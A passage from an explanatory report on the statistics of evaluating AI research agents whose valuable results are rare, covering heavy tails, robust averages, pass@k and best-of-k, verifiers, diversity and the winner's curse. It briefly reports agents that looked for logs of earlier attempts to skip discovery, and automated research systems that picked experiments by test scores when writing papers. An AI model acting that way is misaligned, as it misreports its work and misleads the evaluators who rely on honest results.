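The rule fails because a single result can dominate the error. As shown in the previous section, the largest of n results from a power law with tail index α is typically around n<sup>1/α</sup>. If α is between 1 and 2, that is more than √n, so the error in the total grows about as fast as the largest result. The error in the average is the error in the total divided by n, so it is proportional to n<sup>1/α − 1</sup>. Halving it therefore takes 2<sup>α/(α − 1)</sup> times as many runs. That is 8 times as many at a tail index of 1.5, where the top 1% of results in a Pareto distribution hold 22% of the value, and 64 times as many at 1.2, where they hold 46%.

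These formulas describe large samples. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) proposes a measure, κ (kappa), that also works for small ones. Let M(n) be the average distance between the sum of n results and its expected value. Then κ is defined by M(n) / M(1) = n<sup>1/(2 − κ)</sup>. For a normal distribution, M(n) grows with the square root of n and κ is 0. If M(n) grew in proportion to n, κ would be 1 and extra runs would not improve the average.

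The table gives Taleb's values of κ for Pareto distributions and 100 runs. The fourth column, calculated from κ, shows how many times smaller the typical error is for an average of 100 runs than for one run.

| Tail index | Value held by top 1% | κ | Reduction in error from 100 runs | Increase in runs that halves the error, in large samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40% | 0.77 | 2.4 times | 32 times |
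| 1.5 | 22% | 0.63 | 3.5 times | 8 times |
| 2 | 10% | 0.45 | 5.1 times | just over 4 times |
| 3 | 5% | 0.28 | 6.9 times | 4 times |
| Normal distribution | – | 0 | 10 times | 4 times |

Taleb also estimates that a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3 needs 543 observations to match 30 from a normal distribution. That number comes from a shortcut formula and is much too high. About 60 observations are enough, according to the definition of κ and Taleb's table.

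κ also shows that for small samples it hardly matters if values are lognormal or follow a power law. A lognormal always has a finite variance, so the square-root rule applies to it eventually. But by Taleb's approximate formula, a lognormal with σ = 2 has a κ of 0.89 when the sample grows from one result to two. The figure for a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.25 is 0.83, so at first the average of the lognormal improves even more slowly.

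At a tail index of 1 or less, the average is infinite. The evaluator can make it finite by capping the value of a single result, but the average then depends on the cap. German patents have an estimated tail index of 0.87. For a Pareto distribution with that index, raising the cap from a thousand to a million times the minimum value roughly triples the average.

### Averages that resist extreme values

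Extreme values can badly distort an ordinary average. One alternative is the median-of-means, in which the evaluator splits the runs into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. One extreme result can then distort only one group's average. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) shows that, for any distribution with a finite variance, using 8 ln(1/δ) groups keeps the error to at most s√(32 ln(1/δ) / n) with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of a single run's result.

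For B, the method is useless at realistic sample sizes. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the formula gives 24 groups. With about 1,000 runs, each group contains about 42, and only 19% of groups will include a hit. The median group average is therefore almost certain to be zero. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only an error below about 22 units, because B's true value is 5 and an estimate of zero is off by 5.

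The median-of-means needs about 76,000 runs to guarantee an error of at most half of B's value. The ordinary average needs about 16,000 for the same guarantee, by Chebyshev's inequality, which also requires only a finite variance. By these formulas, the median-of-means needs fewer runs only when the evaluator wants more than about 99.4% confidence.

Another option is the trimmed mean, which drops an equal number of the highest and lowest results before averaging. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) proves that it has similarly good error bounds when the variance is finite and is close to optimal for heavier tails. But if an evaluator drops the ten highest and ten lowest of 1,000 runs of B, the trimmed mean will be zero nearly 99% of the time, because B rarely produces more than ten hits.

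Trimming all of a research agent's extreme scores removes the hits along with the errors, so the evaluator should instead check those scores to find the errors among them. Trimming is sensible when an extreme value is probably a faulty measurement.

A better formula for the average would not solve the problem, as Lugosi and Mendelson prove with an example very similar to B. If one agent's rare results are each worth 1,000 units and another's each do 1,000 units of damage, both agents produce only zeros until a rare result turns up. Until then, any estimation method must give the same answer for both, so it will be badly wrong about at least one. Lugosi and Mendelson also prove that when the variance is infinite, no method can beat the slow rate of improvement in the worst case. To use fewer runs, an evaluator needs other information or stronger assumptions.

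### Extrapolating from smaller successes

One such assumption is that rare successes follow the same pattern as common ones. An evaluator could then measure an agent's results on easier problems, or its moderately good results, and extrapolate to the rare successes.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) studies how to predict the share of problems a model will solve in many attempts from its results in far fewer. A common method plots this share against the number of attempts on logarithmic axes, fits a straight line by linear regression and extends it. This method predicted poorly, and some of its predictions exceeded 100%. Linear regression assumes the points are independent and equally precise, but here they all come from the same attempts and differ in precision. The true curve may also not become straight until well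 beyond the numbers of attempts measured.

Kazdan and colleagues' own method assumes that each problem has a fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The method fits the curve to the counts of successes and failures and allocates more attempts to the hardest problems. Kazdan and colleagues checked its predictions against 10,000 real attempts per problem and found them more accurate than those of the older methods.

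The method works because a model's results on problems it solves 20% or 2% of the time help predict its results on problems it solves 0.2% of the time. For a research agent, this would require that breakthroughs lie on the same curve as ordinary successes. That may be true of maths problems of increasing difficulty, but it is more doubtful when a hit depends on a new idea that easier problems never require. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from their failures. The data were insufficient to test it on success rates below 1 in 10,000.

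When results have a continuous value, an evaluator can extrapolate from the highest ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a sample of 900 inputs to forecast the highest probability of a rare behaviour among 90,000, by fitting a line to the ten highest values in the sample. In one set of tests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation and useful as a warning of rare dangers, but B is worth only about six times as much as A, so a tenfold error could reverse their ranking.

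The standard estimate of a tail index from the k highest results has a standard error of about 1/√k of its value, or 32% for ten results. If the estimate is 1.5, the true index could easily be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.0. In a sample a hundred times as large, the best result should grow about 10-fold if the index is 2.0 and 100-fold if it is 1.0.

Extrapolation also needs results between failure and a hit. B has none, so there is no tail to fit until it produces its first hits. A real agent's failed runs may differ in quality, and a score that captured those differences would help, provided that a higher score means a hit is more likely.

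### Choosing the test tasks

Choosing tasks carefully can save a lot of money when success is common. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways to choose a subset of tasks from ten benchmarks. One of the best groups tasks by features such as software project and description length, then takes tasks from each group in turn. For one agent, it cut a programming test from 500 tasks to 100 and the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was within 0.8 points of the true one.

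Picking the hardest tasks made the estimates worse, because an agent's success rate on hard tasks differs from its success rate on all tasks. When a language model rated the difficulty of the same 500 tasks on several factors and the evaluators kept the hardest fifth, the typical error was 25.8 points, compared with 3.3 for a random choice.

All these benchmarks had typical failure rates between 27% and 77%, so the savings may not carry over to rare hits. If an agent can produce hits on only three of 500 tasks, a random sample of 100 will miss all three about half the time. Sampling by category helps only if the categories separate those three from the rest.

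An evaluator who knows in advance which tasks can produce hits needs far fewer runs. If two agents have hit rates of 0.5% and 1%, and all their hits come from the same tenth of the tasks, their rates on those tasks are 5% and 10%. Telling the agents apart then takes 430 runs each on those tasks, instead of 4,700 on the full set. Dividing the measured rates by ten gives the rates for the full set. But if some hits come from the other tasks, these estimates will be too low, and the ranking may be wrong.

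*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) hypothesizes that results vary most between runs when a task is at the edge of an agent's ability, because all runs succeed on easy tasks and fail on impossible ones. If so, tasks at that edge are the most informative for comparing agents. However, the edge differs from agent to agent, so tasks that suit one agent may not show what another can do.

An evaluator may only want to find a good agent, without measuring exactly how good it is. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026), a paper on product experiments in companies, describes a 2020 result that a company should test many ideas with small samples, rather than a few with large ones, when the quality of ideas is heavy-tailed. This is presumably because the best ideas are good enough to stand out even in a small test. The same approach could work for variants of an agent whose average results differ enormously.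 It would not help with a hundred variants of B, most of which would produce nothing in a small test.

### Updating after a run of failures

An evaluator who already has some idea of an agent's hit rate can use Bayesian statistics to combine that idea, called the prior, with the results. The method treats the prior as though it came from earlier runs.

Suppose similar agents have had hit rates of around 1 in 200, and the evaluator gives this information the weight of 200 runs. The prior is equivalent to one hit and 199 misses (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 199). After n further misses, the expected hit rate is 1 / (200 + n), so it falls to 1 in 300 after 100 misses and to 1 in 400 after 200. If the 201st run is a hit, the expected rate returns to about 1 in 200.

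After 200 misses, the agent's observed hit rate is zero, but with this prior its expected value is still 2.5 units per run if each hit is worth 1,000 units. That is about three times A's expected value of 0.8, and it doesn't fall to 0.8 until 1,050 misses. An evaluator choosing between the two agents should therefore keep choosing the one with no hits until then, provided they can do enough runs to benefit from a rare hit.

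This conclusion depends heavily on the weight of the prior. If the same average of 1 in 200 counts as much as only 20 runs, 200 misses reduce the expected rate to 1 in 2,200, and the agent is worth less than A. If it counts as much as 2,000 runs, the rate only falls to 1 in 220. Evaluators should therefore set the weight before seeing the results and explain where it comes from. Otherwise, anyone who likes an agent can defend it after any number of failures by claiming to have been very confident at the start.

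### Skill and luck in private equity

Investors in private equity face a similar problem when they try to judge which firms are skilled. These firms buy or back companies through a series of funds, each lasting about ten years. Venture capital firms, which back start-ups, are the closest parallel to research agents because their returns are especially skewed.

Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, analysed 1,924 funds from 831 firms and found lasting differences between the firms. The top quarter's expected returns were 7 to 8 percentage points a year higher than the bottom quarter's.

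Investors could hardly tell which venture capital firms had the highest expected returns. Among firms with five past funds and an average return in the top quarter, only 37% belonged in the top quarter by expected return, compared with 25% by luck alone. Even after 50 funds, far more than any firm in the data had managed, the figure would be just 53%. Korteweg and Sørensen conclude that investors would need to see 25 or more funds from each firm to identify the best ones with reasonable certainty, but the median firm had managed only one.

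Lasting differences between firms accounted for only 3.5% of the variation in venture capital funds' returns. At that ratio, a firm needs about 28 independent funds before skill explains as much of the variation in average returns as luck does. Funds from the same firm that overlap in time are not fully independent, because they share market conditions and often strategies. Across all types of funds, this overlap accounted for about 44% of the apparent persistence in returns.

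Research agents are easier to study than funds in one respect, because an evaluator with enough money can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, whereas a fund takes ten years to produce its results. However, the agent's developers may replace it before anyone has paid for enough runs.

The study also shows that detecting differences within a group is easier than identifying its best members. Korteweg and Sørensen consider 60 firms that make two investments each, where half of all the investments succeed. If every firm had the same 50% chance, about 15 firms would succeed twice, 30 once and 15 never. If 20 firms fall into each group instead, and the same pattern holds in a large enough sample, some firms must be better than others. But a firm with two successes may still be mediocre but lucky. If firms' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, such a firm has a 70% chance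 of being in the best third.

The same reasoning applies to agents with rare hits. If 60 agents all have B's hit rate and get 100 runs each, they will produce about 30 hits, spread over about 24 agents. If all 30 hits came from just 15 agents, with two each, the agents' hit rates would almost certainly differ, but two hits would be weak evidence about any one agent.

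## Average, hit rate or best result: choosing what to measure

Agent B has a higher average value than agent A, so B is the better choice for anyone who can run it enough times. The choice is harder when the agent with the lower average produces the better top results. Suppose every run of agent C produces a result worth 10 units, while agent D produces a result worth 100 units in 1% of its runs and nothing in the rest. Over 100 runs, C produces 1,000 units and D produces 100 on average. But if all 100 runs attempt the same problem and the user needs only one answer, C's runs are worth 10 units and D's are worth 63 on average, because D has a 63% chance of producing at least one 100-unit result.

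The ranking also depends on how many runs the user can make. C's best result is worth 10 units however many runs it makes. The expected value of D's best result from k runs is 100 × (1 − 0.99<sup>k</sup>), which is 1 unit for one run, 9.6 for ten and 10.5 for eleven. A user who needs only one answer does better on average with C for up to ten runs and with D for eleven or more.

### Six measures

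The table shows six measures for C and D. A hit here is a result worth at least 50 units, and each run costs $300.

| Measure | Definition | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value | Total value divided by the number of runs | 10 | 1 |
| Median value | Middle value when the runs are in order | 10 | 0 |
| Hit rate | Share of runs that produce a hit | 0% | 1% |
| pass@100 | Chance of at least one hit in 100 runs | 0% | 63% |
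| Best-of-100 | Expected value of the best of 100 runs | 10 | 63 |
| Value per $1,000 | Mean value divided by the cost of a run, if checking is free | 33 | 3.3 |

The median is zero for any agent that produces nothing in more than half its runs, however valuable its hits. It describes what a user will typically get from one run, but it is a poor way to rank research agents.

The hit rate and pass@k depend on the threshold. If a hit only had to be worth 5 units, C's hit rate would be 100% and D's would still be 1%. Best-of-k needs no threshold, but the evaluator has to estimate the value of each result. The estimates for the few best results matter most, and those results are usually the hardest to value.

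Many comparisons of agents leave out cost. Kapoor points out in *Developing rigorous AI evaluation for trustworthy science and policy* that an agent can top a leaderboard by being 1% more accurate at 100 times the cost. Checking results also costs money, and in research it can cost more than producing them. At $300 a run, before checking costs, B yields 16.7 units per $1,000 and A yields 2.7. If a script checks A's results for free but each run of B needs a $5,000 expert review, B yields only 0.94 units per $1,000 and A is the better buy. The verifier described earlier passes all of B's real hits and one in 200 of its worthless results. If it serves as a cheap first check, the expert needs to read only about one run in 100, which adds $50 to the average cost of a run. B then yields 14.3 units per $1,000 and is again the better buy.

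### Estimating pass@k and best-of-k

An evaluator could estimate pass@10 by making ten runs, noting whether any succeeded, and repeating the whole exercise many times. It is cheaper to make n runs once and consider every possible group of k among them. If h of the n runs succeeded, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − (n − h choose k) / (n choose k),

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k runs from n. The fraction is the share of groups that contain no success. Each group is a fair sample of k independent runs, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.

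Estimating pass@k by putting the observed success rate into the formula 1 − (1 − h/n)<sup>k</sup> gives a result that is too low on average. With one success in ten runs, the formula gives 41% for pass@5, while the unbiased estimate is 50%.

The same idea works for best-of-k. Put the n values in order from the lowest, x<sub>1</sub>, to the highest, x<sub>n</sub>. The value x<sub>i</sub> is the best of a group if the group's other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 runs below it. The unbiased estimate is therefore

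best-of-k = Σ x<sub>i</sub> × (i − 1 choose k − 1) / (n choose k),

with the sum running from i = k to n. If four runs are worth 0, 1, 2 and 9 units, the six possible pairs have best values of 1, 2, 2, 9, 9 and 9, so the estimate of best-of-2 is 5.3. The mean of the four runs is 3.

These formulas use the data efficiently, but their estimates can still be far off when the sample contains few or no hits. The top result always has a weight of k/n. If 100 runs of B produce one hit, the estimate of best-of-10 is 100 units, about twice the true value of 49. If they produce none, which happens 61% of the time, the estimate is zero. The formulas also require k to be no larger than n. When k equals n, there is only one possible group, and the estimate is the best result observed. Garikaparthi and colleagues and Li and colleagues both report the best of three runs from exactly three runs, so each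 task supplies a single observation of the best.

### How the best result grows

The best of k results from a power law with tail index α grows roughly as k<sup>1/α</sup>, so when α is 1.5, running ten times as many runs makes the best result about 4.6 times as large. The table gives the expected best result for a Pareto distribution with this tail index and a minimum value of 1, and for a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

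| Runs | Pareto, tail index 1.5 | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 123 |
| 100 | 58 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 268 | 149 |

Going from one run to 1,000 improves the best result by half for the bell curve and multiplies it by about 90 for the Pareto distribution. A lognormal distribution falls in between. With σ = 2, its typical best result grows by a factor of 4.6 between 100 and 1,000 runs, the same as for the Pareto, but by a factor of only 3.5 between 1,000 and 10,000.

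Even with a heavy tail, the best result grows more slowly than the total cost, which rises in proportion to the number of runs. The user should stop when another run would add less value to the expected best result than it costs. For the Pareto distribution in the table, the k-th run adds about 1.8/k<sup>1/3</sup> units. If a unit is worth $1,000 and a run costs $300, the user should stop after about 210 runs.

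### When to judge by the best result

Judging an agent by its best result makes sense if the user will use only that result, can recognise it among the others, and loses little on the misses. The right measure is then expected best-of-k, the average value of the best result in k runs, where k is the number of runs the user will make. Proving a given theorem nearly meets these conditions, because one correct proof is enough, a proof checker can recognise it, and failed attempts use only computing time.

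The first premise fails when results add up. Ten treatments for different diseases are worth more together than the best one alone, so an agent that finds such treatments should be judged by its mean value. C is therefore worth more than D when each run is on a separate problem.

Even on a single problem, a user may want to combine results from several runs. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) puts agents in five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden laws, and scores an agent by its best run of three in each world. If one run finds two laws and another finds a different two, a scientist could combine them and have four, but the score counts only two. In such cases the evaluator should score the runs' combined results.

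If the user cannot recognise the best result at all and has to pick one at random, its expected value is again the mean. Usually the user has an imperfect verifier, and the right measure is then the true value of the result that the verifier selects. Suppose each run has a probability p of being correct, and the verifier passes every correct result and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of passed results that are correct is

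p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of runs does not appear in this formula. More runs make it more likely that something will pass, but they do not make a result that has passed more likely to be correct. (When a user selects by a noisy score instead, the winner's score also tends to be too high.)

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) sampled many solutions to each short programming task, used the task's ordinary tests as the verifier, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to see which of the passing solutions were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed the ordinary tests. Some of these models were so unreliable that even with unlimited attempts they could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model of the time.

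*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) later reported that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This and the earlier finding can both be true, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so fewer of its passing answers are wrong even if each mistake is harder to detect. An evaluator should therefore measure the verifier's error rate again for each new agent.

The third premise fails if misses do damage. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct solution a value of 1, a wrong solution that passed the tests a penalty of 0 to 8, and no credit or penalty if nothing passed. Each model made up to K attempts at a task and stopped at the first solution that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best K was five or less for all four models in the main analysis, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. Kapoor gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, for which a single attempt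 was best at a penalty of 8. With a high enough penalty, the best K was zero.

Each new attempt at a task is as likely to be right as the last, but free attempts can still make results worse because tasks differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so further attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong.

For example, suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard. An attempt at an easy problem succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise visibly fails. An attempt at a hard problem has a 1% chance of being correct and a 5% chance of being wrong but passing the check. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one that passes scores -1, the average score per problem is 0.43 with one attempt, 0.46 with two, 0.44 with three and 0.17 with 100.

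This result is less discouraging for research than for routine coding. If a correct answer to a hard problem in the example were worth 100 units, more attempts would keep increasing the expected gain, even with five wrong answers for each correct one. Half of the hits the verifier reports for B are false, but another run is still worthwhile as long as a false hit does less harm than a real one does good. The danger is greatest on problems an agent cannot solve at all, because every result that passes is wrong and extra runs only add to the harm.

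Some misses do harm whether or not anyone believes the result, for instance when an agent deletes a colleague's data. Since any run can do such harm but only the best one provides the benefit, the net value of k runs is the expected value of the best result, minus k times the average cost and harm of a run, minus the cost of checking.

### Average and peak in current tests

In ResearchGym, the agent's average and best results are far apart. The GPT-5 agent completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average, and it beat the older methods in one of 15 runs, by 11.5%. Its pass@1 is therefore 6.7%, while its pass@3 is 20%, because it had three tries at each of five tasks and succeeded on one task. The successful run also beat the withheld solution, which came from a paper that a leading machine-learning conference had singled out in 2025.

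That run is good evidence that the agent could sometimes match recent published work, but weak evidence of how often. With one success in 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.2% to 32%. Garikaparthi and colleagues found a similar gap with Claude Code running Opus 4.5 and Codex running GPT-5.2. All these models date from 2025, so the rates are out of date.

The gaps were smaller for the newer models that Li and colleagues tested on engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 led overall on both measures, with an average score of 0.739 and a best-of-three score of 0.790. GLM-5.2 had a higher average than GPT-5.5 (about 0.68 against 0.66) but a lower best-of-three score (0.757 against 0.772).

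Cost also changes the comparison with Opus. In the main comparison, a run of Opus cost about $90 at list prices and a run of GPT-5.5 cost $16.50. Three runs of GPT-5.5 therefore cost about $50, and the best of them scored higher on average than one run of Opus. Users can get this saving in practice because these tasks come with a verifier that can identify the best run.

An agent's average score can also rise without its best score improving. When Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code in the harnesses that each model's developer provides, the models' results became more consistent, but their best-of-three scores hardly changed. A rising average may therefore mean only that an agent makes fewer mistakes.

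A high best-of-k score does not necessarily indicate a hit, either. Li and colleagues had AI models judge whether each model's best solution to each task used a new method. Of the 252 solutions, only three were judged new, and the rest mostly adapted or combined known techniques. On a test of engineering skill, the best of three runs mainly measures how good a model's engineering is when it does well.

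### Runs that share an idea or a problem

Like the earlier calculations for B, best-of-k assumes that runs are independent. If k runs share a weakness, they are equivalent to fewer than k independent runs.

When problems differ in difficulty, the average hit rate is not enough to predict how many an agent will solve over repeated runs. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 problems and have an average hit rate of 1%. One has a 1% chance on every problem, and the other always solves one particular problem and never solves the rest. With 100 runs per problem, the first agent can expect to solve 63 problems and the second will still solve one. An evaluator who calculates pass@100, the chance of at least one success in 100 runs, from the average hit rate would give both agents 63%. The evaluator should estimate pass@k separately for each problem and then average the estimates.

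Runs on the same problem may also repeat an idea, which lowers the best result more when value is heavy-tailed. Suppose 90% of an agent's runs pursue the same idea, each of the others tries a new one, and repeating an idea always gives the same result. Then 100 runs contain about 11 different ideas. With a tail index of 1.5, their best result is typically worth 23% as much as the best of 100 independent draws. With the bell curve in the table above, it would be worth about 90% as much.

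Better models may not solve this problem. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that stronger models produce better individual ideas, but that each additional idea adds less variety. Tang and Yang studied 37,802 ideas from four agent frameworks and six models, and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*.

Runs can also influence each other by accident. In early tests by Rowstron and Chadha, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts when they could reach them. An agent that reads old logs no longer has to discover the laws for itself, so the researchers then isolated the runs. A user who only wants the answer might welcome such sharing, but an evaluator should treat runs that share information as one larger run.

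### Does variety lead to better results?

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of diversity among research agents, found that diversity helps. It analysed 11,000 attempts at MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions originally held for people. It recorded which type of model the agent planned to train in each of an attempt's first ideas, up to five. It measured diversity as the Shannon entropy, −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>, where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of ideas that use type i. The entropy is 0 if all the ideas use one type and 3 if they are spread evenly over eight.

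Agents with more diverse ideas won medals more often, with a correlation of 0.57. But the stronger language models also had more diverse ideas, so model strength alone might explain the correlation.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with a single model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the competitions. They changed the instructions so that the agent would propose similar ideas. The share of tasks on which it considered no more than two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search method and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

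This is better evidence that diversity helps, though the new instructions also dropped a request to vary how complex the ideas were. About half of the decline came from two competitions on converting written text to its spoken form, where the less diverse agents repeatedly tried to use the same model, T5, and ran out of time. The more diverse agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. Much of the benefit came from avoiding repeated failure, so the experiment is weaker evidence that diversity leads to exceptional results.

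In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) found that neither diversity nor computing cost was significantly associated with an agent's final result. They measured diversity by counting the distinct families of solutions an agent's code went through during a run. They ran six agents, all using GPT-5.4, three times on each of 18 machine-learning tasks, for 324 runs of 100 steps each. Runs did better when they improved early, moved far from the starting code and kept to a few main directions.

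The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured the variety of an agent's starting ideas, while Zou and colleagues measured how much its code changed qualitatively over a long run. A team can gain from considering five approaches at the start and still do best by working steadily on one of them. The benchmarks also differ. On MLE-bench, variety helped most by making agents less likely to end up with nothing, and that outcome is already less likely on FML-bench because each agent starts with working code.

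Zou and colleagues also found that the value of a broad search depends on the task. An agent that kept every change that improved the score did well when many small changes helped, and nearly matched the best agent overall. When few changes helped, agents that explored several branches tended to do better. An agent that started with the simple method and branched out when it stopped improving beat all six other agents. When hits are rare, very few changes help, so variety should matter more than it does for the average task in either benchmark.

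But variety is not enough, because an original idea may not work. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared systems that generate research ideas and found that The AI Scientist, an agent that carries out whole projects, was among those with the most feasible ideas. With GPT-5.4, its ideas were also the least original. An evaluator who measures only how often ideas work will favour such a system, even if its ideas have little chance of producing a hit.

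Neither study measured diversity between separate runs, which determines how much best-of-k grows with k. An evaluator could measure this diversity by counting the distinct ideas in k runs, and report the count next to the best result.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

With a fixed budget, an evaluator can test many ideas briefly or a few thoroughly. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the earlier result that companies should test many product ideas when quality is heavy-tailed. The paper models a company with a supply of ideas and a limited number of users to test them on. If n users try an idea, its measured effect has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation for one user. The company then adopts every idea it expects to be beneficial, given the test result and what it knows about ideas in general.

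The best strategy depends on whether the tail index, α, is above or below 3. A small test reliably detects only effects much larger than its error, say those above 7σ/√n. In a power law, the frequency of effects of size x is proportional to x<sup>−(α+1)</sup>. The value the test finds is therefore proportional to the integral of x × x<sup>−(α+1)</sup> from 7σ/√n upwards, which is proportional to n<sup>(α−1)/2</sup> and so grows faster than n only if α is above 3.

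If α is below 3, the exponent is below 1 and each extra user adds less than the one before, so the company should spread its users over all its ideas. If α is above 3, each extra user at first adds more than the one before, so a company with few users should concentrate them on a few ideas. In this model the gains from different ideas add up, so the company maximises total value, not just the value of its best idea. Even so, when the tail is heavy, most of the total comes from a few ideas that are easy to detect.

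The working paper *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) applied the model to 1,466 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, which averaged 19 million users each. For the main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, the estimated tail index was 1.15. On this measure, running 20% more experiments with the same total number of users would have raised the expected gain by about 18.5%. But for two measures of long-term use, the estimated index was about 4, which favours a few large experiments. The best way to test the same products could therefore depend on which measure the company chose.

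The model makes testing look easier than it often is. It assumes that experiments require no resources except users, and *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) notes that the model leaves out false discoveries and the cost of implementing ideas. Under similar assumptions, *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) found that with 250 million users, the best number of tests would be several orders of magnitude higher than current practice. A research group that has to pay for each idea and check each success would stop much sooner.

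The tail indices for patents, companies and drugs in the earlier table are all below 3, so under the model many small tests would be the better choice in research too, if small tests of research ideas are informative. A product change that doubles sales will show up among a few thousand users, but a new training method may show no benefit until someone has debugged it and used it to train a full-sized model.

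The same trade-off applies to the length of a run. In ResearchGym, agents made little progress after about nine hours, although some tasks allowed up to 24. Stopping at nine hours would allow more than twice as many attempts at those tasks in the same total running time, but it would miss anything an agent would have found later. An evaluator can check for late successes by letting a random sample of runs continue to the full limit.

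## Telling real hits from lucky scores and errors

Suppose an agent tries 200 methods that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each one on 500 random questions. The measured accuracies will vary by chance around 70%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The highest-scoring method will land about 2.7 standard deviations above its true accuracy, so the agent will report about 75.5% accuracy for a method that is no better than the other 199.

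This overestimate is called the winner's curse. The name comes from bidding, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs. James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same effect in decision-making in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. Picking the option with the highest estimate can still be the right decision, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses, but it is a mistake to believe that estimate.

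The highest-scoring of three equally good options scores 0.85 noise standard deviations too high on average. With 30 options the excess is about 2.0, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. This overestimate, the optimizer's curse, is smaller when the options really differ, because the top scorer is then more likely to be the best option. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, simulated choices among three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart. When that distance is one noise standard deviation, the highest-scoring option is the best one 73% of the time, but its score is still 0.54 standard deviations too high on average. The 2006 paper gave this figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error.

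If an evaluator takes the best of three noisy scores on each task, and the three submissions are equally good, each task's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. Testing on more tasks does not reduce this bias, because every task's score is biased in the same direction and the errors don't cancel.

Some agents select lucky results before anyone sees them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out whole projects and write the papers. Both systems had access to the test scores when they chose which experiments to report, and both favoured experiments with strong test scores even when the training or validation results were weak. Someone who reads only the finished paper cannot tell how many experiments the system chose from.

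### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length, is to combine each score with prior knowledge of how good such options usually are. This moves extreme scores towards the average and is called shrinkage. If true values and noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate of an option's true value is

m + (score − m) × τ<sup>2</sup> / (τ<sup>2</sup> + s<sup>2</sup>),

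where m is the average true value, τ is the standard deviation of the true values and s is the standard deviation of the noise.

An evaluator can estimate τ from the scores, because their variance is τ<sup>2</sup> + s<sup>2</sup>. Suppose 200 methods average 70%, and the standard deviation is 2.5 points for their scores and 2 points for the noise. Then τ<sup>2</sup> is 6.25 − 4 = 2.25, which is 36% of the scores' variance, so the evaluator should expect 36% of any method's lead over the average to be real. A winner that scored 77% has an estimated true accuracy of 72.5%.

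Shrinkage can change the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others. With the same τ, one method's score of 78% on a small test with a noise of 4 points shrinks to 71%, while another's score of 76% on a larger test with a noise of 1 point shrinks only to 74%.

The formula lowers the scores of real hits too much, for example from 90% to 77%, because under a bell curve such hits would almost never occur. Suppose instead that one method in 200 is exceptional, with a true accuracy anywhere between 70% and 100%, and that the rest follow the bell curve. The best estimate for a score of 77% is then 72.7%, almost the same as before, but a score of 90% stays at 90%, because an ordinary method would almost never score that high by luck. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a method with a similar effect, which can shrink results by different amounts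 in different experiments.

But a bug can easily raise an ordinary method's score to 90%, for instance by letting it see the answers. Shrinkage corrects only for the kinds of error the evaluator included in the statistical model.

### Most results that pass may be false

Suppose one result in 200 is a hit, and a verifier passes 90% of hits and 5% of everything else. Out of 10,000 results, 50 are hits and 45 of those pass. Of the other 9,950, about 498 pass. Only 45 of the 543 results that pass, or about 8%, are hits.

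Rejecting more bad results increases the share of passed results that are real hits far more than catching the last few hits does. A verifier that passed every hit would raise that share from 8% to only 9%, while reducing the fraction of other results it passes from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share from 8% to 47%.

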